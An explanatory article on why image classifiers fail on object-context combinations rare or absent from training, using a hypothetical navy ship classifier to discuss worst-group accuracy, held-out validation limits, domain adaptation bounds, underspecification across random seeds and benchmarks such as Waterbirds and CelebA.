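# Why image classifiers fail in contexts missing from their training data, and why validation does not show it

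## What it means for a classifier to meet an unfamiliar context

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list: cat or dog, tumour or healthy tissue, warship or freighter. It learns how to decide from examples. Developers collect pictures and label them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. For more than a decade, most image classifiers have been deep neural networks, which have millions of these numbers and can pick up almost any regularity that helps to predict the label. Some of these regularities are in the object's surroundings rather than the object itself, and a classifier that depends on them can go wrong when the object appears somewhere else.

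The standard example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on green pasture and camels on sand, so the colour of the ground is nearly enough to separate the two animals. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the example to show how the function a developer had in mind can differ from the function that fits the training pictures. The two functions give almost the same answers on ordinary photographs but different answers on a cow in the desert.

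### Four groups of ships

Suppose a navy wants a classifier that can tell its own ships from foreign ones. Its archive has many photographs of its own ships, nearly all taken in home waters because the ships are based and the navy's photographers work there. The photographs of foreign ships come mostly from patrols and port visits abroad. The photographs can be divided into four groups by label (own or foreign) and location (home waters or abroad).

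| | Home waters | Foreign waters |
|---|---|---|
| **Own ship** | Common: ships at or near their bases | Rare: ships on deployment abroad |
| **Foreign ship** | Rare: visitors and intruders | Common: ships near their own ports |

The rare groups are a navy's own ships in foreign waters and foreign ships in home waters. The navy would presumably care a lot about classifying both correctly.

Context is whatever surrounds or accompanies the object without deciding its label. Here it includes the waters, the coastline behind the ship, the light and the make of the camera. A group consists of all examples that share one label and one context, and a group label records which group an example belongs to. The training distribution is the process that filled the archive, including its lopsided mix of ships and places.

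### How developers train and score a classifier

Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Standard training picks the internal numbers, written θ, that make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label and $n$ the number of photographs. This is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula does not include the waters and gives every photograph the same weight, so a group with few photographs contributes little to the sum.

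To score the trained classifier, developers use a held-out split, a part of the collected data that they set aside at random before training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that because the division is random, both parts of the data come from the same generating and sampling mechanisms. So although the held-out photographs are new to the classifier, they have the same mix of ships and waters as the training photographs. Accuracy on such examples is called in-distribution accuracy. A distribution shift is any difference between the examples a model trained on and those it meets in use, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different distribution.

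The usual score is average accuracy, the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly. If $\alpha_g$ is the share of group $g$ among the test examples and $A_g$ the accuracy within that group, then

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g \alpha_g A_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A_g.$$

Average accuracy can stay high while accuracy in a rare group is very low, because large groups dominate the average. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the groups' relative sizes, but someone has to label the groups before it can be measured. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) assume that the developer knows the group of every training example but that the model does not receive this information when it is used. An archive that records the ship's name but not the place would not give the developer those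 groups until someone went through the photographs.

### Core features, context features and the word "spurious"

A core feature is a property of the object that indicates the label in every context, such as the shape of a ship's hull or the arrangement of its masts and radar domes. A context feature, which papers usually call a spurious feature, predicts the label only while objects and contexts are paired as they were in the training data. Examples are a familiar pier or the colour of the sea. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of what defines the object, and spurious features as those that tend to occur alongside the object without being part of it.

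Features that are part of an object usually keep predicting its label when the context changes, but not always. Paint is part of a ship, for example, and if the navy's own ships all happen to be the same shade of grey, that shade predicts the label well until the ships are repainted. How a classifier performs in unfamiliar contexts depends on whether the features it uses still predict the label there, even if those features are part of the object.

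Researchers use "spurious" in several senses. In statistics it means non-causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. Tidal range and the brightness of the night vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in this sense, but it can still be used to predict the tide. Bell and Wang read 65 papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it did not generalise to new data, because a human would not have used it, or because it did harm.

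Navies keep their ships near their bases, so the link between own ships and home waters is not an accident of sampling, and an analyst could sensibly use it as a hint. It is still a spurious correlation in the sense used here, because it holds in the training distribution and can break elsewhere. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. That can't be true of the training data, where the attribute predicts the label well, so the definition must refer to the wider range of situations in which the model might be used.

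Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, use Bayes' theorem to separate what the object contributes to a prediction from what the context contributes. Write $x_{\text{core}}$ for the core features of a picture $x$, $a$ for its context and $y$ for the label. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y).$$

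For the label "own ship", the leftmost factor measures how strongly the hull points to that label, and $P(y)$ is the share of own ships in the archive. The middle factor accounts for the context. If the waters had nothing to do with whose ship it was, this factor would equal one and have no effect. In the navy's archive it is well below one for a hazy silhouette off a foreign coast, so it lowers the probability of "own ship". After a deployment abroad the true factor is different, but the classifier still uses the old one.

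When the hull is clear enough to determine the label by itself, the middle factor for the correct label is also one, because the waters add no further information. An ideal predictor for the archive would therefore use the waters only where the hull left some doubt. Real networks can rely on context much more than that because of how they are trained.

### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

Papers often run together three situations that put different demands on a classifier.

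In the mildest case, the archive contains some photographs of own ships abroad, and such photographs become common once the fleet deploys. Every kind of picture the classifier receives is already in the archive, and only the proportions have changed. Researchers usually call this subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues and *Mind the GAP* (2024) both write the training distribution as a mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the distribution in use as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution of pictures within group $g$. The $P_g$ stay fixed while the weights change, and the developer does not know the new weights in advance.

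Worst-group accuracy is a useful measure because it is the lowest average accuracy that any re-mixing of the known groups could produce. Average accuracy is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, and it equals the lowest when all the weight is on that group. Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument about the loss, which lets them search over a handful of groups instead of all possible mixtures.

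The problem is worse if nobody has ever photographed an own ship abroad. The training data then includes own ships, and foreign ships in foreign waters, but no own ships in foreign waters. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses the term compositional shift for cases where such an unseen combination appears after training. Its running example is waterbirds and landbirds on water and land backgrounds, with one of the four combinations missing from training. A model trained in the standard way to predict bird and background together assigns the missing combination a probability of zero.

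The gap is not necessarily hopeless, because the other three groups carry information about the fourth. In ship terms:

own ship abroad = own ship at home − foreign ship at home + foreign ship abroad

Foreign ships appear in both kinds of waters, so comparing them shows how the change of waters affects a picture, and one can then apply that change to own ships at home. Mahajan and colleagues prove that this works if label and context each add a separate term to an "energy" that determines how probable a picture is. A model of that form that exactly fits the three known groups is then also correct for the fourth. This is a strong assumption, and own ships that carried extra deck equipment only when abroad would already strain it.

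The same theory shows that a lot depends on which cells of the table are empty. If both rare groups are missing, only own ships at home and foreign ships abroad remain, and no sum of this kind yields an own ship abroad. Since the hull and the waters always match in this archive, a rule based on the waters fits every photograph exactly as well as a rule based on the hull, and more photographs of the same two groups would not change that.

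In the remaining situation, the context is wholly new. For example, the fleet sails into Arctic ice, and the archive has no picture of any ship in ice. This is usually called domain shift, and papers call the task of coping with it domain generalisation. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying such problems, defines the task as one in which the training and test domains do not overlap. The training images might come from some hospitals and the test images from another, or the two sets might come from different automatic wildlife cameras. The archive at least contains the scenery for own ships abroad, but it has no icy scenery and therefore no evidence of how ice relates to the label.

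Papers differ in how they use these terms. Koh and colleagues use "domain shift" for all the changes they study, whereas Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, use it only for a new domain, such as a new hospital. Yang and colleagues count contexts with no training data as a form of subpopulation shift. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, distinguish spurious correlation, where label and context go together in training but not in the test, from low-data drift, where some contexts are scarce in training, and unseen data shift, where some are absent.

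That scheme has no separate name for unseen combinations. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the scheme and illustrates spurious correlation with training data that contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts. A blue square would be a new pairing of a known shape with a known colour, which Mahajan and colleagues call compositional shift. The training data in a paper on "spurious correlation" may therefore contain a few counterexamples or none, and the reader has to check which.

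Real collections also mix the cases. Jeon and colleagues point to a set of wildlife photographs in which the test cameras are new and the number of pictures per species is very uneven. Which case a single photograph belongs to can also depend on how finely the contexts are divided. Suppose a photograph shows an own ship in a foreign port. If all foreign waters count as one context, the photograph belongs to a rare group. If each port is its own context, the photograph is an unseen combination when the archive has only foreign ships in that port, and a new context when the archive has no pictures from there. The finer division may be more useful if the port looks unlike anywhere else in the archive.

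### Overfitting and deliberate attack

Overfitting is the first failure developers learn to look for. A network might memorise its training photographs, identifying each by an accidental detail such as the exact pattern of the waves. It would then label all of them correctly but do badly on any others. Testing the network on the held-out split reveals this failure, which is the purpose of the split.

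A classifier that relies on the waters passes that check, because the held-out photographs have the same link between ships and waters as the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on both the training data and the held-out split but fails on data from a different distribution, where the intended rule still works. An overfitting rule, by contrast, already fails on the held-out split. They illustrate shortcuts with a set of simple pictures of stars and moons. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner, the moons are always in the other two corners, and the moons are smaller. A network could sort these pictures by shape, by position or by counting white pixels. All three rules succeed on held-out pictures from the same set, so testing on more such pictures would not reveal which rule the network had adopted. Finding out requires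 pictures with the positions or sizes shuffled. The preference for shape also comes from the people who set the task, not from anything in the original set.

The two failures can occur together. A large network may classify most of the archive by the waters in each photograph and memorise the few photographs of own ships abroad as exceptions, so that it overfits within that group. Sagawa and colleagues describe this problem as a gap between training and test accuracy that is small on average but large for the worst group. A held-out split can show that gap only if it contains enough photographs from the rare group and someone scores them separately.

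An unfamiliar context differs from a deliberate attack, which needs an opponent. A 2022 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* proposes repainting warships so that an enemy's classifier mistakes them for container ships, and calls such changes physical adversarial attacks. In a digital attack, the opponent alters the image file, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. When a navy's own ship is photographed in a foreign port, no one has searched for a weak spot in the classifier, and both the ship and the photograph are ordinary. The two kinds of failure may still share part of their cause. Geirhos and colleagues argue that tiny alterations fool networks at least in part because networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people would never use. If so, a successful attack is a sign that the classifier may be relying on a shortcut.

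## Why a held-out sample from the same source misses the failure

Suppose the navy's archive holds 10,000 photographs and a developer has two classifiers to choose from. The water classifier uses only the sea and the coastline, and labels every ship "own" in home waters and "foreign" everywhere else. The hull classifier ignores the waters and gets 2% of the photographs wrong in every group.

| Group | Photographs | Water classifier | Hull classifier |
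|---|---|---|---|
| Own ships, home waters | 4,950 | 100% | 98% |
| Own ships, foreign waters | 50 | 0% | 98% |
| Foreign ships, foreign waters | 4,950 | 100% | 98% |
| Foreign ships, home waters | 50 | 0% | 98% |
| **All photographs** | **10,000** | **99%** | **98%** |

A random held-out split has roughly the same mix as the archive, so the two classifiers' expected scores on it are 99% and 98%. A developer who chooses the higher-scoring classifier will choose the one that misclassifies every own ship abroad and every foreign ship at home.

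When the fleet deploys, half the ships to be classified are in waters that are unusual for them. The water classifier's accuracy drops to 50%, while the hull classifier's stays at 98%. In general, if a share $r$ of ships is in unusual waters, the water classifier scores $1 - r$, so it beats the hull classifier only while $r$ is below 2%. In the archive $r$ is 1%, so a held-out sample from the archive ranks the water classifier higher, and that ranking is wrong wherever $r$ is above 2%.

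A larger held-out split makes the developer more likely to pick the wrong classifier. On 200 photographs, the water classifier should make about two mistakes and the hull classifier about four, so chance could easily reverse their order. On 2,000 photographs, the expected counts are 20 and 40, and the developer will almost certainly pick the water classifier.

The choice need not be limited to these two classifiers. Suppose the hull classifier's mistakes all come from haze: in 4% of the photographs in each group the hull is unreadable, and the classifier guesses and is right half the time. A better classifier would use the hull when it is visible and the waters when haze hides it. It would be wrong only about hazy photographs in the rare groups, which are 0.04% of the archive, so it would score 99.96% on the held-out split and 96% in the rare groups. It would have the highest held-out score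 of the three, and its performance would be acceptable to the navy. The problem with the two-way choice arises because this better classifier is not an option. Whether real training offers anything like it is an empirical question.

### What the score does guarantee

The 99% is a perfectly good estimate of something. If the held-out photographs are independent draws from one distribution, and the developer fixed the classifier before scoring it on them, then the number of mistakes behaves like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. Write $e$ for the classifier's true error rate on that distribution and $\hat{e}$ for the rate observed on $n$ held-out photographs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, then gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

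$$e \le \hat{e} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 2,000 photographs and 95% confidence, the Hoeffding margin is 2.7 percentage points. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound. If the classifier makes 20 mistakes in 2,000, its true error rate is at most about 1.5%, at the same confidence. If the developer scores two classifiers on the same split and keeps the better one, the Hoeffding margin grows only to about 3 points. The guarantee is widely useful because it holds whatever features a classifier uses, but for the same reason it does not show the developer which features those are.

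The guarantee covers future photographs only if they come from the same distribution. The inequality fails across domains, as *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out, and so does the usual bound on error. We can use the held-out photographs to estimate the error rate for the archive's mix of ships and waters, but we cannot infer the rate for another mix without some further assumption. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, a paper from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) warn that testing on held-out data does not guarantee good performance in deployment.

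### How much an average reveals about one group

Even with the distribution unchanged, the average error $e$ puts only a weak limit on the error in a small group. It is the sum of the groups' errors, each multiplied by the group's share. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For a group with share $s$ this means

$$e_{\text{group}} \le \frac{e}{s}.$$

If the average error is 1%, own ships at home, with a 49.5% share of the archive, have an error of at most about 2%, which is a useful guarantee. For own ships abroad, with a 0.5% share, the bound is 200%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway. The same is true whenever the average error $e$ is at least as large as the group's share $s$. The average alone can't give a tighter bound. The two rare groups together make up 1% of the archive, and the water classifier gets all of them wrong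 with an average error of only 1%.

To be sure that the classifier gets fewer than 10% of photographs of its own ships abroad wrong, the navy would need an average error below 0.05%, or one mistake in 2,000 photographs. Showing this with 95% confidence from the average alone would take about 6,000 held-out photographs classified without a mistake.

A test that gives every group equal weight can still hide a failure in one group. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, worked with tables of data instead of pictures. In a simulation, they gave a pre-trained model examples from four groups, two with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each, then tested it on the four groups in equal numbers. Mean accuracy over the groups was about 66%, but accuracy in the worst group was about 31%. Dividing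 the average error of 34% by each group's 25% share again gives an upper bound on that group's error above 100%, so the average could not rule out total failure in one group without separate scores for each.

### Ten photographs of own ships abroad

Separate scores reveal a shortage of data. If the developer sets aside a random fifth of the archive, the held-out split will contain about ten photographs of own ships in foreign waters. Suppose the classifier gets all ten right.

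If its true error rate in this group is $p$, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. The largest error rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

So a perfect score on ten photographs still allows the classifier to be wrong about one own ship in four.

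Doctors have the same problem with complications that have not happened yet. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons assume, as a rule of thumb, that the risk could still be as high as $3/n$ after $n$ operations without a complication. They state the rule for $n$ above 30. At $n = 10$ it gives 30%, which is slightly too high. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* advises using the exact binomial calculation when there are few events or none.

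The classifier must label 59 photographs without a mistake to bring the upper limit on its error rate down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. The archive has 50 photographs of the navy's own ships abroad. If the navy used all of them for testing and the classifier made no mistakes, the limit would still be 5.8%, and the classifier would have been trained without any examples of the group.

Ten photographs can reveal a severe failure much more reliably than they can rule out a moderate one. The water classifier would get all ten wrong, which would be obvious to anyone who scored that group separately, but those mistakes would lower the overall score by only half a percentage point.

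### When the source never produces the combination

Without the 100 rare photographs, the archive contains only own ships at home and foreign ships abroad, and so does any held-out split of it. The water classifier then scores 100%, and the hull classifier still scores 98%. Even a hull classifier that made no mistakes could only tie with the water classifier.

Let $P$ be the training distribution, and let $f$ and $g$ be two classifiers that give the same answer on every picture that $P$ can produce, so that $P(f(X) \neq g(X)) = 0$. They get equal scores on any held-out sample from $P$, whatever its size, even though their answers on other pictures can differ completely.

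A held-out sample can reveal failures on rare combinations. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of what the source produces, a split of 2,000 photographs will almost certainly contain examples of the disagreement. But the split contains no examples of an unseen combination, so deciding which classifier is right about it requires information from outside the sample, such as new photographs or an assumption about structure like the one that lets Mahajan and colleagues reconstruct a missing group from three others.

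This failure can occur even with unlimited training data. In *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove that a model can have the lowest possible average loss on the training distribution, be nearly perfect there, and still fail when the mix of groups changes but each label's overall share does not. The proof does not show how often real models fail this way.

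Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) turned the two-classifier argument into an experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They used strings of brackets instead of photographs, which let them control exactly what the source could produce. One possible rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A stricter rule also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that no bracket closes before it has opened. Each of the million training strings satisfied both rules or neither, so the labels did not distinguish between the two rules.

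The researchers trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the parts of the network that pick out relevant positions in the input), the strength of a penalty on large weights, the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Every network reached at least 99% on held-out strings. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of brackets in an improper order, where the two rules disagree. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, as the counting rule requires, and another rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. Networks with two or three layers could end up with either rule, depending on the settings and the random seed.

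A small third cluster of networks classified the new strings by the first bracket alone, which is harder to explain if a network simply learns one of the available rules. They can't have used this rule on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the negative examples and they scored at least 99%. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar input. If so, even a correct account of how a network classifies held-out data may not describe how it classifies other data.

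Held-out data cannot separate such networks by their answers, but their internals can give a clue to which rule they will apply to new strings, at least for small networks on an artificial task. On ordinary strings, some networks had attention heads that tracked whether the brackets nested, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings.

Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six networks to label photographs of faces as male or female. When they linked hair colour to the label in training and broke that link in the test, average accuracy fell from 99.1% on a random held-out split to 28.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks must have been relying on hair colour. New hair colours alone did much less damage. When training covered only black and blond hair, equally common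 for both labels, and the test used brown and grey, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%.

The held-out scores were also a poor guide to which network to choose. In the tied version, DenseNet-121 had the highest held-out score, 99.8%, but got 24.2% of the new pairings right, while VGG-11 had the lowest, 98.7%, and got 33.7% right. Six networks tested on one artificial shift are weak evidence about rankings in general, and comparisons of far more models have often found that held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift rise together.

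### Networks that differ only in their random seed

The two ship classifiers were a hypothetical example, designed to disagree. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues looked for such disagreement among networks that developers would normally regard as interchangeable. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores in the training domain. In their account, a held-out score indicates how a model will perform on future data from the same distribution, and models with equally strong scores can still behave differently on other data.

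In their main image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. On the ordinary ImageNet test, the copies scored 75.9%, with a spread of only 0.11 percentage points.

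The researchers then ran stress tests, which use pictures intended to differ from the training distribution. On pixelated versions of the photographs, the average score fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points, about twenty times the spread on ordinary pictures. Copies two standard deviations below and above that average would score about 15% and 25%, and a developer could not have told them apart by their scores on ordinary pictures.

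All the copies in that test did badly on pixelated pictures, but only the differences between them are underspecification, because the training procedure left those differences to chance. The copies differed much less on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and rooms. Pixelation is also a change in image quality, so it is not much like putting a ship in unfamiliar waters. Another experiment by D'Amour and colleagues is closer to that case. They trained networks to grade photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and models that performed similarly on familiar types of camera differed more on a type missing from the training data.

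The navy's problem with rare groups differs from underspecification because the water classifier has the better held-out score, so the selection process would favour it whatever the seed. Underspecification is closer to the case of the unseen combination, where the scores tie and something arbitrary decides which classifier is chosen. A developer who trained fifty networks and found that they all behaved alike abroad would have ruled out much of the chance variation, but all fifty might still rely on the water.

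Rainey and colleagues repeated the design with radar. They trained 50 copies of a smaller network on simulated radar images of ten kinds of ground vehicle, again changing only the starting weights, and tested them on real images taken from a much steeper angle. The best copy got 95.6% of these right and the worst 10.5%. The researchers looked closely at two copies that had scored 95.7% and 96.1% on simulated images like those used in training. On the real images, these two scored 26.3% and 80.7%.

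This set of copies provides less clear evidence than the ImageNet one, because scores on simulated images at a slightly higher angle than in training already ranged from 87.7% to 97.0%, and the steep-angle test had only 114 images of two vehicle types. Still, a gap of 54 points is far too large to be due to chance, even with 114 images. The two copies also scored 67% and 91% on real images from about the training angle, so a modest departure from the training distribution was enough to reveal a difference between them.

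Variation between seeds also affects comparisons between designs. If two copies of one design can differ significantly when only their seeds differ, a significant difference between single copies of two designs is weak evidence that either design is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to the statistics that medical-imaging researchers use to claim that one model beats another, which raises the amount of evidence they need.

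### A bound on error in a new domain

Learning theory does have something to offer a developer who must move a classifier from one domain to another. The classical result is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Call the archive the source domain $S$ and the deployment the target domain $T$, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training could return. For every classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

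$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The left side is the error in deployment. The first term on the right, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the error on the source, which a held-out split estimates well.

The middle term measures how much the two domains differ for classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$. Two classifiers may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and half of $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest such gap between disagreement rates for any pair in $\mathcal{H}$. Checking whether classifiers agree requires no labels, so the navy can estimate this term from unlabelled photographs of the new deployment. The full theorem adds a term for the sampling error in this estimate.

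The last term, $\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} [\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)]$, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two domains. It includes an error rate in the target domain, so measuring it requires labelled data from there. The proof needs $\lambda$ because it compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves this minimum. In the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement can differ between domains by at most the middle term, and in the source domain it is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these terms gives the bound, with the two errors of $h^*$ summing to $\lambda$.

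In the ship example, let $\mathcal{H}$ contain only the water classifier and the hull classifier, and let half the ships in the target domain be in unusual waters. The two classifiers disagree on about 3% of the archive and 50% of the new photographs, so the middle term is 0.47. The hull classifier has the lowest combined error, with 2% in each domain, so $\lambda$ is 0.04. The bound on deployment error is then 52% for the water classifier, whose true error is 50%, and 53% for the hull classifier, whose true error is 2%.

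The bound is nearly exact for the bad classifier and almost useless for the good one, and it ranks them in the wrong order. This happens because the middle term and $\lambda$ are the same for every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, so the bound ranks classifiers only by their source error. Measuring disagreement is still useful. If two classifiers give different answers on half the new photographs, their error rates there must add up to at least 50%. The navy can learn this without labelling any photographs, but it can't learn which classifier is wrong.

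It is usually reasonable to assume that $\lambda$ is small, since some classifier ought to do well in both places, but the assumption could fail if a foreign navy bought ships of the same class as the navy's own. The new photographs would look just like the old ones and the middle term would be close to zero, but a hull that used to identify the navy's own ships would now often belong to a foreign one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point about methods that try to make two domains look alike: reducing the divergence is not enough if no classifier does well on both. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes how later bounds can avoid $\lambda$ by measuring how well the correct labelling rule of one domain would work in the other, but that quantity also depends on the correct labels in the new domain.

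For deep networks, the bound's structure is more useful than its numerical value. The sampling term grows with the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of how many different labellings the classifiers can produce. With a VC dimension of one million and 10,000 unlabelled photographs from each domain, this term alone is above 100, although the error rate being bounded cannot exceed 1.

Even a cleverer method would need assumptions. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a method with labelled source data and unlabelled target data is not guaranteed to succeed unless the unlabelled distributions are similar and some available classifier does well on both domains. This holds even if each picture would get the same label in either domain. A common remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. The paper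 also presents pairs of problems that look identical to the developer, where this remedy greatly helps in one and does severe damage in the other.

Developers can get a bound that better distinguishes between classifiers if they know the groups and only the mix of groups will change. For each label, Yi and colleagues take the largest difference in a model's average loss between any two contexts, then average these differences over the labels. They prove that this quantity plus the ordinary gap between training and in-distribution loss bounds the difference between the loss under any new mix and the training loss. If the loss simply counts mistakes, the quantity is 1 for the water classifier, which is always right about own ships at home and always wrong about them abroad, and 0 for the hull classifier. Developers can finally rank the two correctly, using data the navy already has. But the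 estimate requires a group label on every photograph and at least some examples of every combination, and its precision depends on the size of the smallest group, which in this archive is 50 photographs.

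## Experiments that control which objects appear in which contexts

Researchers can build image datasets in which a real network can learn the same shortcut as the navy's imaginary water classifier. They choose how often each object appears in each context during training, train a network in the standard way, and then measure its accuracy separately on every combination of object and context.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

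The best-known dataset of this kind is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on an ocean or lake, and 95% of landbirds appear in a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

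The test set has a different mix, with half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, so that the rare groups have enough pictures for a reliable score. A plain average over this set would give the rare groups much more weight than they have in training, so Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Their average estimates in-distribution accuracy. An unweighted average would be lower for the same network, so Waterbirds averages from different papers are comparable only if the papers weighted the groups the same way.

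The researchers also used two datasets in which nobody assigned the contexts. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the context is gender. The smallest group is blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nobody", so a negation predicts the label "contradiction". The smallest group is pairs in which the first sentence implies the second and the second contains a negation.

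For the images they used a ResNet-50 that already had general training on photographs, and for the sentences BERT, a standard language network. Standard training gave these results:

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

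All three networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. The Waterbirds network got all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land right and failed only on new pictures, so a developer who checked its accuracy on the rare groups in the training data would have found nothing wrong.

Waterbirds on water make up about 22% of the Waterbirds training set and landbirds on land about 73%. By the bound $e/s$ from the previous section, an average error of 2.7% means an error of at most about 12% for waterbirds on water and 4% for landbirds on land. The network therefore handled both kinds of bird and both kinds of scenery well in their usual pairings, so the unusual pairing must account for most of the drop to 60%. The same argument is weaker for CelebA, because blond men may be harder to classify for other reasons. For example, short hair shows less of its colour.

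The network had memorised its rare examples, and a penalty on large weights can prevent this. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty to 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds. Average accuracy was still 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit every training example, and standard training gives up accuracy where doing so lowers the average least. In the worst group, waterbirds on land, the network classified only 20 of the 56 training examples correctly (35.7%).

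On CelebA, a strong penalty raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%. A developer who tuned the penalty by average accuracy would have picked the network that was worse on the rare group, just as the navy's held-out split favoured the water classifier. Stopping early did even more damage on Waterbirds, where average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after one pass through the training data. Both the penalty and early stopping helped when combined with group DRO, which trains for the worst group instead of the average.

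### Broken links and new backgrounds

When an own ship appears in a foreign port, the classifier may have seen that port in training with other ships, or the port may be new to it. Hidayat (2026) tested these two possibilities separately in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small colour photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of photographs, so the background alone was enough to identify the digit. One test kept the same photographs but shuffled which digit they went with. Another used photographs that the network had never seen.

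With four backgrounds per digit, a small network got 37.5% right on shuffled backgrounds and 45.7% on unseen ones. When Hidayat averaged the predictions of eight such networks, the scores rose to 42.1% and 67.6%. A background that had appeared with another digit in training was therefore more harmful than an unseen one. Hu and colleagues' face experiment had a similar result. A network trained without any backgrounds scored about 94%, so the digits were easy enough to read.

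The single network's accuracy on shuffled backgrounds also rose with the number of backgrounds per digit, from 37.5% with four to 71.3% with eight and above 91% with 32 or more. In every case the background predicted the digit perfectly in training, and accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures stayed high. But with more backgrounds, a network had to memorise more to use them. A classifier trained on pictures of a navy's ships at a single pier may therefore be more likely to fail elsewhere than one trained on pictures from fifty harbours, even if the harbours identify the fleet as reliably as the pier does.

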